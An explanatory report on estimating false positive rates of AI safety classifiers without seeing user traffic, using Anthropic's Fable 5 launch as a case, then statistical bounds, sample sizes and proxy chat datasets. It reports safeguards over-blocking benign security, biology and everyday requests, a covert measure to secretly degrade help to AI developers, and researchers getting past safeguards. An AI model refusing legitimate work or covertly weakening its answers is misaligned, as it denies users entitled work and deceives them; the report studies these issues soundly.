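# Estimating false positive rates of safety classifiers without seeing real user traffic

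## What the false positive rate measures and who can see the traffic

A safety classifier is an automated system that scores a request to an AI service, or the service's response, for danger and triggers an action when the score passes a threshold. The action may be a refusal or a fallback, in which a less capable model answers in place of the one the user chose. Developers of the most capable language models run such classifiers because models that help programmers and biologists could also help people who plan cyberattacks or biological weapons. The classifiers miss some dangerous requests and stop some harmless ones, such as a patient's question about a lab result or a programmer's request to fix a bug.

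The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless requests that the classifier flags. Measuring it directly would mean drawing a large random sample of user requests, sorting them into harmful and harmless, and counting how many of the harmless ones the classifier flagged. Often nobody can do this. Contracts and privacy rules may forbid developers to read their customers' prompts, developers don't keep some prompts after the model has answered, and outside auditors almost never see any. Anyone who wants the rate then has to estimate it from other evidence, such as counts of flags or tests on prompts collected for the purpose. The estimate also needs a clear definition, because companies, journalists and users have used "false positive" for quantities that differ by large factors.

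### Scores, thresholds and four counts

Claude Fable 5.1, a language model that the AI company Anthropic released in September 2026, has a fairly typical classifier design. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests, describes a cybersecurity safeguard with two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, screens all traffic and escalates whatever it marks as related to cybersecurity. A separate language model, trained as a classifier, then examines the escalated conversations, and its verdict and the probe's together determine whether the system blocks them. An escalation that doesn't lead to a block doesn't affect the user, so only the whole system's false positive rate matters to users, and it can be low even when the probe's is high.

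Someone has to choose the threshold, which is the score at which the system acts. Lowering it catches more harmful requests and also stops more harmless ones. Better training can separate the two groups more cleanly, but for a given classifier, moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. A false positive rate therefore describes a classifier at a particular threshold on a particular date.

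Take a service that receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which its classifier flags 500. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 200 of the million requests were harmful and that the classifier caught 150 of them. Every rate then comes from four counts:

| | Harmful | Harmless | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 999,450 | 999,500 |
| All requests | 200 | 999,800 | 1,000,000 |

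The flag rate, the share of all requests that the classifier flags, is 500 in 1,000,000, or 0.05%. The FPR is 350 in 999,800, or about 0.035%. The true positive rate (TPR), the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags, is 150 in 200, or 75%. The false share of flags, the share of flagged requests that were harmless, is 350 in 500, or 70%. Prevalence, the share of all requests that are harmful, is 0.02%.

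The same 350 requests make up 70% of the classifier's flags and 0.035% of harmless requests. A critic could truthfully say that most of the flags are wrong, and the developer could truthfully say that the classifier leaves more than 99.9% of harmless requests alone. The two percentages differ so much because nearly all requests are harmless, so even a tiny error rate on them produces more false alarms than correct flags.

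The service itself observes only the right-hand column. The other columns require a reference label for each request, which is a judgment of whether the request is harmful, used to score the classifier. Another day might bring 600 harmful requests, of which the classifier catches 450, and only 50 false alarms. The service would again count 500 flags in a million requests, and the TPR would again be 75%. But false alarms would make up only 10% of flags, and the FPR would fall to 0.005%, a seventh of what it was.

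### The Fable 5 launch figures

Confusing these quantities had practical effects in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, with extra classifiers so that the public can use it. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competitor), and flagged requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic wrote on its June 9 launch page that the safeguards triggered, on average, in less than 5% of sessions, and that in its early data more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback.

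This is a flag rate, the share of all sessions in which a safeguard fired, whether the user was a would-be attacker or a student. Anthropic acknowledged on the same page that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, but it did not state how many of the affected sessions were harmless. Two days later Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic splits Claude Fable 5 amid cyber risk fears*, quoted Varin Khera, chief technology officer of the security firm SECStrike.ai, who said that Anthropic had reported "a roughly 5% false-positive rate". Khera added that his firm's own testing had found significantly more cases in which legitimate security prompts set off the safeguards. The two results are not comparable, because Anthropic averaged over sessions on all subjects, while Khera's firm sent security prompts, which the classifier exists to examine. Both could be right, since if security work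 made up 2% of sessions and 80% of those fell back, it would add only 1.6 percentage points to the overall average.

Developments Today's *A powerful model lands with an immediate usability problem*, which is based on a Fast Company report, gave a much smaller number. It said the cybersecurity and biology fallback affected about 0.05% of queries and attributed the figure to Anthropic. The launch page contains no such figure. The closest match in Anthropic's documents is 0.03%, which was for a different safeguard. The original system card described a measure that would covertly make Fable 5 less effective at developing frontier language models. Anthropic estimated that this measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The blogger thezvi quoted the passage in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, and Goldman (2026) reported the same 0.03% in Fortune,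 in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. After AI researchers protested, Anthropic replaced the covert measure with a visible fallback, and the revised description in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 no longer includes the estimate.

The source of the 0.05% is less certain. The Developments Today article also relays Anthropic's explanation that a visible safeguard must be broader than a hidden one. Anthropic gave that explanation publicly for the language-model-development safeguard, so the 0.05% probably belongs to that safeguard as well, perhaps as a new estimate for its visible version. It is very unlikely to describe the cybersecurity and biology classifiers.

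Meanwhile, complaints about the safeguards accumulated. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force security group, as saying that Fable rejected anything even tangentially related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. The security veteran Matt Suiche reported that asking for secure code was enough to trigger a rejection. Developments Today listed RNA sequencing data from sheep, résumé editing and shopping lists among the prompts that users said had triggered the safeguards. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" for launch, as Goldman reported. These accounts are enough to establish that the classifiers made mistakes, some of them hard to defend, but not to estimate a rate, because people rarely post about the requests that went through. They do show which kinds of requests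 were wrongly flagged, which an average over all sessions hides.

Independent evaluators found the same unevenness in more systematic tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described several organizations that could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. This is also consistent with "less than 5% of sessions", because the tasks in a benchmark are similar, and if one triggers the classifier, the rest probably will too.

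### Requests, sessions and organizations

The figures of 5% and 0.05% look a hundredfold apart, but part of such a gap can come from the unit alone. Let *p* be the chance that the classifier wrongly fires on a harmless request, and let a session contain *n* such requests. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the session is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.05% and *n* = 200, this comes to 1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. So a classifier that wrongly stops one harmless request in 2,000 interrupts nearly one in ten harmless sessions of that length. For sessions of 20 requests the figure is 1%, and for sessions of 1,000 requests it is 39%. If every session had 100 requests, stopping 0.05% of requests would interrupt just under 5% of sessions. If every session had a single request, 5% of sessions would mean 5% of requests. Anthropic did not give the length of a typical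 Fable session alongside its 5% figure, so that figure cannot be converted into a rate per request.

The independence assumption is mostly false. Anthropic explains in its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A harmless file that looks suspicious once will probably look suspicious again. Users who switch back to Fable after a fallback may trigger another one, because the original request is still part of the conversation. Clustered errors affect fewer sessions than the formula predicts, but they affect those sessions repeatedly. If false alarms always came in runs of ten, a per-request FPR of 0.05% would affect only about 1% of 200-request sessions, but users in those sessions would find the product close to unusable.

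A rate close to zero across a whole service can still mean serious disruption for a few customers. Anthropic's estimate for the original language-model-development safeguard was 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations had sent an average volume of requests and received all the interventions, roughly 30% of their requests would have been affected. They probably send far more than average, which would make the true share smaller.

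The right unit depends on the purpose. Engineers comparing two versions of a classifier want a rate per request, because it does not change when conversations get longer. Someone deciding whether to give the model a day-long programming task wants to know the chance that it will finish without an interruption. It is better for a developer to count both directly than to derive one from the other, because the independence formula can fail badly. The developer also needs a rule for counting fallbacks. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request to Fable 5 went automatically to Opus, but the API blocked the request by default and gave a reason, unless the customer had set up a fallback. Counting only fallbacks would miss those blocks.

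### Harmless by which standard

This report has so far used "harmless" without defining it, and the word can mean at least three things. A request can be harmless under the developer's written policy, harmless in fact because answering it would have caused no damage, or harmless in the opinion of the user who sent it.

Anthropic's post on the safeguards gives an unusually detailed policy for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, sorting requests into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as developing ransomware, are far more useful to attackers than to defenders. High-risk dual uses include penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system to find its weaknesses) and developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). Low-risk dual uses tend to be defensive, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Benign uses include debugging, patching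 and reading logs. Anthropic intended the classifiers to block all prohibited uses and, for the time being, high-risk dual uses. It expected many low-risk requests to go through but still blocked a large fraction of them, and it did not intend to block benign ones.

A bank might hire a penetration tester to attack its own network. Under the policy, blocking the tester's request is a correct flag, but the request was harmless and the tester will regard the block as a mistake. Anthropic says the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in who is doing the work and with what authorization. A prompt rarely contains reliable evidence of either, so even a reviewer who could read all the traffic would be unable to compute the FPR in the factual sense.

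In the running example, suppose 60 of the 150 flagged requests in the "harmful" column came from authorized testers. There are 350 false alarms under the policy but 410 once the testers' authorization is taken into account, so the false share of flags rises from 70% to 82% with the same classifier and traffic. Biology is a real example. Anthropic's help page lists it among the categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026, but also says that Fable still redirects a large fraction of dual-use biology queries and is not recommended for professional drug development. These statements are consistent under the written policy, because the classifier is supposed to redirect such queries even when they come from a drug designer.

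The policy standard is the practical one for estimation because two reviewers can apply the same text to the same prompt and compare their answers. Its weakness is that the developer writes the policy and can lower the published rate by broadening the list of forbidden topics, which turns false positives into correct flags. A policy-based FPR is therefore informative only alongside the policy, ideally with a separate count of blocked requests that the developer admits are usually innocent.

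*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately set its classifiers to flag some requests it knew were likely benign, a band it calls a safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and the margin for Fable 5 was much larger than in any earlier launch. One reason for the margin is to avoid missing harmful requests. Another is to limit jailbreaks, which are unusual ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards. With a wide margin, a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary reaches only material that was probably innocuous anyway.

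Making a safeguard visible may also raise its false positive rate (FPR). When Anthropic made its covert safeguard visible, its developer account, ClaudeDevs, warned that visible safeguards are easier to work around and that keeping them robust would mean more false positives for a while (*Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*). According to the same statement, reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the covert version could aim more narrowly and ship with "very few false positives". Anthropic published no measurements to support either claim, but the mechanism is plausible, and it would mean that an FPR partly reflects how hard the developer expects people to try to get around the safeguard.

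Anthropic is not quite consistent about whether blocks inside the margin count as false positives. The Fable 5.1 system card defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", which, read literally, excludes blocks inside a deliberate margin. Yet *Redeploying Fable 5* describes margin blocks as false positives. So does Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which reports that Fable 5 deliberately launched with almost all biology queries blocked and announces an update that cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. The second usage is better, because if whatever the developer chose to block counted as harmful, any classifier that worked as designed would have an FPR of zero. The reference label should depend on the content of the request, not on where the threshold is set. This rule does not settle whether low-risk dual uses, which Anthropic says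 it does not consider highly concerning, count as harmless, so an estimate has to state how it labels them.

### Sixty percent fewer of what

The Fable 5.1 release shows how much a change in what a policy allows can affect the reported number of false positives. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the newest cybersecurity safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives than before". Part of the reason, given in the next sentence, is that users could now use the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. The announcement also says that users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, should expect around 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards.

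Interventions and false positives are different quantities and can fall by different amounts, as an invented example shows. Suppose the old safeguards intervened 100 times over some number of sessions: 40 times on plainly benign work, 30 times on vulnerability finding that the old policy restricted, and 30 times on requests that both policies forbid. Over the same number of sessions, the new safeguards allow vulnerability finding, intervene on benign work only 10 times, and still make the 30 justified interventions. Total interventions fall from 100 to 40, or 60%, while mistakes on benign work fall from 40 to 10, or 75%. If both periods are judged by the new policy, the old blocks on vulnerability finding also count as mistakes, and false positives fall from 70 to 10, or 86%. With other starting numbers, interventions could have fallen by 60% through the policy change alone, with no improvement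 on benign work.

There is evidence that the policy change does not explain all of the actual drop. For the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity-related traffic from two older models and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's had, though more than the classifiers of two other current Claude models did. The old policy already classed this kind of work as benign, so the improvement is a real reduction in false positives. Anthropic did not say how much of the 60% it accounts for.

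The significance of the 60% reduction also depends on the baseline. The system card compares Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 "at launch", whereas the announcement refers only to the previous safeguards on Fable 5, which had changed since launch. The US government applied export controls to the model on June 12, after Amazon researchers found a way past its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access. When the company restored access on July 1, it had added a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also, by its own account, flagged benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A 60% reduction from that higher July level is a smaller improvement than the same reduction from the June level.

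### Four levels of access

Which of these quantities someone can estimate depends on which parts of the traffic they can see. A developer with readable logs is in the best position. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began requiring 30 days' retention of all traffic on models of that class, including traffic from business customers. It promised to record every instance of human access and to delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases, and it named reducing false positives as one of the purposes. Reviewers with such logs can sample flagged and unflagged requests, label them, and estimate all four cells of the table. However, the retention rule somewhat changes the traffic they see. Some of the outside evaluators in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* withheld their proprietary prompts from Fable 5 because of the rule, and businesses with confidential material have similar reasons to avoid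 the model.

Sometimes a developer can process traffic, and may store it, but no human is allowed to read it. Software can still count flags and pass each conversation to an LLM judge, a language model that assigns the labels. Anthropic did roughly this for one of its tests of Fable 5.1: it sampled traffic about vulnerability discovery, graded it with a language model, and combined the grades by a method meant to preserve users' privacy. The developer gets totals but cannot read a disputed conversation to check the judge's label. Zero data retention is a tighter restriction, under which the provider does not keep a customer's prompts and responses after processing. Any statistic that the system did not compute while handling the request is therefore lost.

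A customer may also hold the only copy of the logs. For example, in the system Anthropic announced with Fable 5.1, enterprises store the data on their own cloud infrastructure and by default do any human review themselves. The customer often knows things the developer cannot learn from the text, such as whether an employee who asked for an exploit was hired to write one. But it knows this only about its own staff, and it has an interest in calling blocks mistaken.

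An outsider with only an account can't see other users' traffic, but can send prompts and observe the responses. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* used this method. It sent Fable 5 harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions across academic subjects, with Opus 4.8 as the control, and measured the false positive rate as the fraction that the classifier refused. There is little doubt that these prompts are harmless, while most developers can't be as sure about their own samples. But few people use Fable 5 to answer multiple-choice exams, so the rate on real traffic may differ. The study also warns that its rates are a snapshot, since Anthropic can retune the classifier on its servers at any time without changing the model. The method also requires being able to tell when the classifier has fired. Under the covert safeguard that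 Anthropic first described on June 9, an account holder would have received a weakened answer without notice, and so could not have counted how often the classifier fired.

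## What a count of flags can prove, and how many prompts a test needs

Operators who can't read their service's traffic can usually still count how often its classifier fires. That count and a rough estimate of how common harmful requests are put a ceiling on the FPR, but they don't show how far below it the true rate lies. Testing the classifier on prompts known to be harmless is one way to estimate the true rate, though the test has to be large when the rate is low.

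### A ceiling from two counts

Every flag falls on either a harmful request or a harmless one, so the flag rate is the sum of two parts:

flag rate = prevalence × TPR + (1 − prevalence) × FPR.

Solving for the FPR gives

FPR = (flag rate − prevalence × TPR) / (1 − prevalence).

The service knows its flag rate but usually neither the prevalence nor the TPR. The FPR is highest if the classifier catches nothing harmful, so that all its flags are false alarms. Setting the TPR to zero gives the ceiling:

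FPR ≤ flag rate / (1 − prevalence).

Using this bound doesn't require reading any prompts. In the running example, the classifier flags 500 of 1,000,000 requests. If 0.02% of requests are harmful, the FPR is at most 500 in 999,800, or 0.05%. If 1% were harmful, fifty times as many, the bound would rise only to 0.0505%. A bad guess about prevalence therefore changes the bound little, as long as harmful requests are rare. The example's flag rate is also realistic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 0.05% for one of Anthropic's classifier systems on production traffic.

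The same bound applies to the launch figure for Fable 5. If few sessions were harmful, the safeguards interrupted at most about 5% of harmless ones.

To get an estimate instead of a ceiling, someone has to supply the missing quantities. With a prevalence of 0.01% and a TPR of 90%, the service receives 100 harmful requests a day and catches 90 of them. The other 410 flags are wrong, and the FPR is 410 in 999,900, or 0.041%. Other assumptions give other answers from the same 500 flags:

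| Harmful requests per million | FPR if TPR is 50% | FPR if TPR is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.045% | 0.041% |
| 200 | 0.040% | 0.032% |
| 500 | 0.025% | 0.005% |

None of the six estimates exceeds the ceiling, but the largest is nine times the smallest. The flag count sometimes sets a floor too. If only 100 of the million requests were harmful, at least 400 of the 500 flags were wrong, even if the classifier caught every attack, so the FPR was at least 0.04%. Most flags must be mistakes whenever attacks are much rarer than flags. If 500 or more requests could have been harmful, the floor is zero.

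The identity can also be used to predict a flag rate from known error rates. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor in which Anthropic's model Claude assesses the safety of its own conversations. At an FPR of 1%, the monitor flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful. Suppose 1,000 in every million conversations were of this kind. The monitor would flag 780 of them along with 9,990 harmless ones, so about 93% of its flags would be false. That may be acceptable if the flags only help reviewers decide what to look at, but it would be a poor way to decide what to block. A service whose total flag rate is 0.05% can't be running a classifier with a 1% FPR on all its traffic.

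### How loose the ceiling can be

Epidemiologists used the same bound during the Covid pandemic, when people worried that mass testing would produce many false positives. According to the guide to the *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Infection Survey*, run by Britain's Office for National Statistics, 159 of 208,730 swabs tested positive over six weeks in summer 2020. Even if all 159 were false positives, the test's FPR was below 0.1%.

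ONS also looked for signs that many of the positives were false. False positives should occur mostly in people without symptoms and continue at a steady rate as the epidemic recedes. If many positives were false, the share without symptoms would therefore rise as infections fell, but the survey data did not show this. This evidence is indirect, but ONS needed only counts and questionnaires to get it, without a second test on each swab.

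A second test can show how far the true rate is from the ceiling. *Lateral flow device specificity in phase 4 (post-marketing) surveillance* (Wolf, Hulmes and Hopkins, 2021) analysed 999,353 rapid tests in English schools and colleges, of which 2,332 were positive. The count alone capped the FPR at about 0.23%. But most people who tested positive also took a laboratory test within five days, which confirmed 80.9% of those results. After allowing for infections that the laboratory test missed, the best fit to the data was an FPR of 0.03%, roughly an eighth of the ceiling. For a safety classifier, reviewing the flagged requests is the equivalent of the laboratory test.

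Counts alone can sometimes lower the ceiling on the FPR. In *LFD mass testing in English schools*, Funk and Flasche studied about 4.6 million rapid tests, 0.22% of them positive, and split the results by week and type of school. Infections varied a lot between these groups. If the test's FPR was the same in every group, it couldn't be much higher than the lowest positive rate in any group, because that rate included all the group's false positives. Combining the groups, they found a 95% probability that the FPR was below 0.07%. If so, at most 3,254 of the 10,272 positives were false.

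A developer could do the same with daily flag counts. If flags fell to 200 per million on some days, and neither the classifier nor the harmless traffic had changed, the FPR could not have been much above 0.02% on the other days either. Comparing different groups of customers is riskier, because safety classifiers make far more mistakes on biology and security work than on most other subjects. A low flag rate among accountants puts an upper limit on the FPR for accountants but is little evidence about the FPR for biologists. Even the swab tests may not have had a single error rate. In a smaller study that Wolf and colleagues also report, the apparent FPR was 0.06% in Liverpool and 1.88% in York, although infections that the laboratory test missed could explain part of the gap.

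### When harmful traffic is common

The bound is nearly useless for a spam filter. If 45% of mail is spam and the filter flags 45.1% of all mail, the ceiling on the FPR is 0.451/0.55, or 82%. The FPR would be that high only if the filter caught no spam and every flag fell on legitimate mail. That is implausible for a working filter, but the count of flags does not rule it out.

A rough estimate of the TPR doesn't help much. If the filter catches all the spam, its FPR is 0.18%. If it catches 99%, the FPR is 1%, and if it catches 95%, the FPR is 4.3%. Each percentage point of uncertainty about the TPR adds about 0.8 points of uncertainty about the FPR, which is more than the error rate of a good filter.

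The bound works for an AI service because the flag rate is small, not because the classifier is accurate. An AI developer would have the same problem as the spam filter if it calculated the bound on traffic where attacks are concentrated, such as conversations that a first-stage probe has already escalated. It can avoid this by dividing by all harmless requests, including those the probe did not escalate.

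### What zero flags can rule out

A tester with a collection of harmless prompts can measure the FPR directly, without knowing the prevalence or the TPR. Suppose the classifier flags none of 3,000 such prompts. The true rate need not be zero, since a rare error may simply not have come up. If the FPR is *p* and the prompts are independent, the chance of no flags in *n* prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, and for small *p* it is very close to

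3 / *n*.

If a classifier flags none of 3,000 harmless prompts, the statistical rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its false positive rate at 3/3,000, or 0.1%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper for drug-safety specialists, describes the rule as standard regulatory practice for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced.

 The same paper traces its discussion in medical journals back to 1975.

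Common test sets are too small to measure rates near 0.05% precisely. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) measures false flags on the 250 safe prompts of XSTest, a public test set. A classifier that flagged none of them could still have an FPR of 1.2%, or about 12,000 false alarms a day on the example service. The service's count of 500 flags already rules out a rate that high.

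To exclude false positive rates above 0.05%, the tester needs 6,000 prompts without a flag. A classifier with a true rate of 0.035% is below this limit, but it would produce about two flags in 6,000 prompts on average and would pass only about one time in eight. A test that demands zero flags is therefore practical only when the true rate is far below the limit the tester wants to establish.

### Exact intervals for small counts

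When the classifier flags at least one of *n* harmless prompts, the tester can calculate an exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval for the FPR. If *x* prompts are flagged, the upper end of the 95% interval is the FPR at which *x* or fewer flags would have a 2.5% chance of occurring, and the lower end is the FPR at which *x* or more flags would have that chance. Standard statistical software computes both.

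The guardrail in *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) flagged 1 of 238 benign prompts, which the paper reports as an FPR of 0.42%. The exact interval runs from about 0.01% to 2.3%. This is enough to show that the guardrail has a lower FPR than the paper's weakest baseline, which flagged 85 of the same prompts. But the second decimal place of "0.42%" is not meaningful, because one more flag would have doubled the figure. *BioFirewall* (2026), which screens genetic sequences, could not set a threshold at an FPR of exactly 1%, because it had 362 harmless sequences, and three flags gave 0.83% while four gave 1.1%.

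Larger tests narrow the interval. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) recalculates published results for systems that detect network intrusions. One system raised 12 false alarms on 6,000 harmless records, a rate of 0.20% with a 95% upper limit of 0.32%. Another raised 2 on 442, a rate of 0.45% with an upper limit of 1.42%. The paper treats the second limit as hypothetical because the system's developers had adjusted the system after looking at the test results. The calculation is valid only if the classifier and its threshold were fixed before the test and the prompts are independent.

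The upper limit also depends on whether the interval is one-sided or two-sided. *MEMSAD* (2026) reported no false positives in 1,000 trials, with an interval of 0 to 0.4%, whereas the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3%. The two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end instead of 5%, so the 3 in the rule becomes about 3.7.

Many evaluations use a simpler formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which relies on the normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this interval has zero width when the count is zero, as if the tester were certain of the rate. For the single flag in *COGNIT-Guard*, it would run from an impossible −0.4% to 1.2%, and that upper end is half as high as the exact interval's. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals over exact ones, which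 tend to be somewhat wider than necessary. They consider the normal formula adequate for benchmarks with thousands of examples, but its accuracy depends on the number of flags, so that advice doesn't apply to very low rates. At an FPR of 0.05%, a test of 3,000 prompts yields an average of 1.5 flags.

### How many prompts a precise estimate takes

Once a test yields a few dozen flags, the normal formula is good enough for planning. For a low rate *p*, the margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*/*n*). If the tester wants the margin to be no more than a fraction *r* of the rate itself, the number of harmless prompts must be at least

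*n* = 1.96² / (*r*² × *p*).

To measure an FPR of 0.05% to within a fifth, so that the interval runs from 0.04% to 0.06%, takes 3.84/(0.04 × 0.0005), or about 192,000 prompts. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, rounds 1.96 up to 2, which would make it 200,000. Requirements for other rates follow from the same formulas:

| FPR | Prompts without a flag needed to exclude a higher rate | Prompts to measure it to within half | Prompts to measure it to within a fifth |
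|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 1,500 | 9,600 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 15,000 | 96,000 |
| 0.05% | 6,000 | 31,000 | 192,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 154,000 | 960,000 |

The relative margin of error is about 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of flags. Measuring a low false positive rate (FPR) to within a fifth of its value therefore takes about 96 flags, and the lower the rate, the more prompts it takes to get them. In a test on credit card transactions, Berlin had 139,315 legitimate ones, but only 13 scored above the strictest threshold. The estimated FPR was 0.0093%, with an exact interval from 0.0050% to 0.0160%.

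Few teams can write 192,000 realistic harmless prompts by hand, and checking that many would also take a lot of work. A developer that is allowed to review flagged requests can instead label the day's 500 flags and divide the number of wrong ones by roughly a million. A rough figure is enough because the exact number of harmless requests barely affects the result.

### Detecting a change

Developers often care less about the exact rate than about whether an update has made it worse. Suppose a retrained classifier might have doubled the FPR from 0.05% to 0.1%. A common standard is a test with an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling (its power) and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. If each version gets its own sample of harmless prompts, the number needed per version is about

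(1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. This comes to about 47,000 prompts each, on which the old version would raise about 24 false alarms and the new one about 47. With 3,000 prompts each, the expected counts would be 1.5 and 3, and chance alone could easily produce or hide such a difference.

Running both versions on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this for comparing language models, because the difference varies less when both models find the same questions hard. For classifiers, only the prompts on which the two versions disagree are informative. In the best case, where the new version repeats all the old version's false alarms and adds as many again, about 16,000 shared prompts are enough. If the two versions make entirely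 different mistakes, sharing prompts adds almost no statistical precision.

Live flag counts are far more sensitive to change than a test on fixed harmless prompts. If flags are independent, a daily count averaging 500 typically varies by about 22 by chance, so a jump to 1,000 would be obvious immediately. But you can't tell from the count alone whether false alarms doubled or the classifier correctly caught a wave of attacks. The fixed prompts include no attacks, so any rise in flags on them comes from false alarms.

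### Several flags from one user

These calculations assume that flags are independent, but false alarms tend to cluster within sessions and users. If the example service's 500 flags were independent, the margin of error on its long-run flag rate would be 1.96/√500, or about 9% of the estimate. If the flags instead always came in groups of five, with each group from a different user, there would be only 100 independent events, and the margin would be 1.96/√100, or about 20%.

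Most real cases lie in between. If each user contributes *m* flags and the correlation between them is *ρ*, the effective number of flags is the total divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With five flags per user and a correlation of 0.5, the 500 flags carry as much information as 167 independent ones, and the margin is 15%. The margin grows if some users cause many more flags than others. If a single customer caused 200 of the flags and 300 other users caused one each, it would be nearly 80%, because the total would depend heavily on whether customers like that one were active. These margins matter when someone uses one day's count to predict other days, but they don't affect the ceiling for the day of the count.

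Test prompts cluster too, especially when testers write many variants of one request. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error, so the test was only as precise as one with about a ninth as many independent questions. On another reading test, RACE-H, the standard error rose by only 10%, so group size alone doesn't predict the effect.

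One way to handle clusters is to resample whole groups instead of single prompts when calculating the interval. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) does this when testing classifiers that check the actions of AI programming tools. Its main test set contains 252 harmless actions, but the intervals come from resampling 44 families of related cases. A service can do the same with its users if it records which account caused each flag, even if it keeps none of the text.

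Resampling fails when there are no flags, because every resample also contains none and the interval has zero width. The rule of three still works if the tester counts groups instead of prompts. If the 3,000 unflagged prompts were really 600 requests in five near-identical versions each, the upper limit on the FPR would be 3/600, or 0.5%, five times the limit for 3,000 independent prompts.

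## Testing on substitute prompts

Measuring a classifier's FPR takes thousands of harmless prompts, and measuring it precisely takes hundreds of thousands. A developer that can't use its customers' prompts has to use a proxy set, which is a collection of prompts that stands in for real traffic. How close the FPR on the proxy set is to the FPR on real traffic depends heavily on the mix of subjects. For example, if all of a classifier's false positives are on biology questions, a proxy set with twice the real share of biology questions will show twice the real FPR.

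### Public chat logs

Published conversations between people and chatbots are the nearest public substitute for real traffic. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave the public free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. Their dataset contains about 1.04 million conversations from April 2023 to April 2024. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains another million, from a website where visitors try out and compare language models.

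Such logs contain vague questions, sudden changes of subject and switches between languages, which test writers rarely think to include. They are also large enough to measure a low false positive rate. At a rate of 0.05%, a million harmless prompts would produce about 500 false alarms.

Their main weakness is that the contributors were unusual. WildChat ran on Hugging Face, a site for machine-learning developers, and links to it spread on Reddit. Zhao and colleagues expect it to overrepresent people in the IT community and, because it required no account, people who wanted to stay anonymous. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) describes most users of the LMSYS site as hobbyists and researchers who wanted to test the latest models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) found that these users tended to send adversarial and explicit prompts early in their conversations.

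WildChat's mix of topics differs greatly from that of a mainstream product. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared a larger release of WildChat with 2024 conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Among people who used each service on ten days or fewer, programming made up 14.5% of WildChat conversations and 5.1% of Copilot's. Creative writing made up 21.6% and 3.5%, and travel 0.6% and 3.2%. A classifier that often wrongly flags code would therefore have a higher false positive rate on WildChat than on Copilot, but a lower one than on a service for professional programmers.

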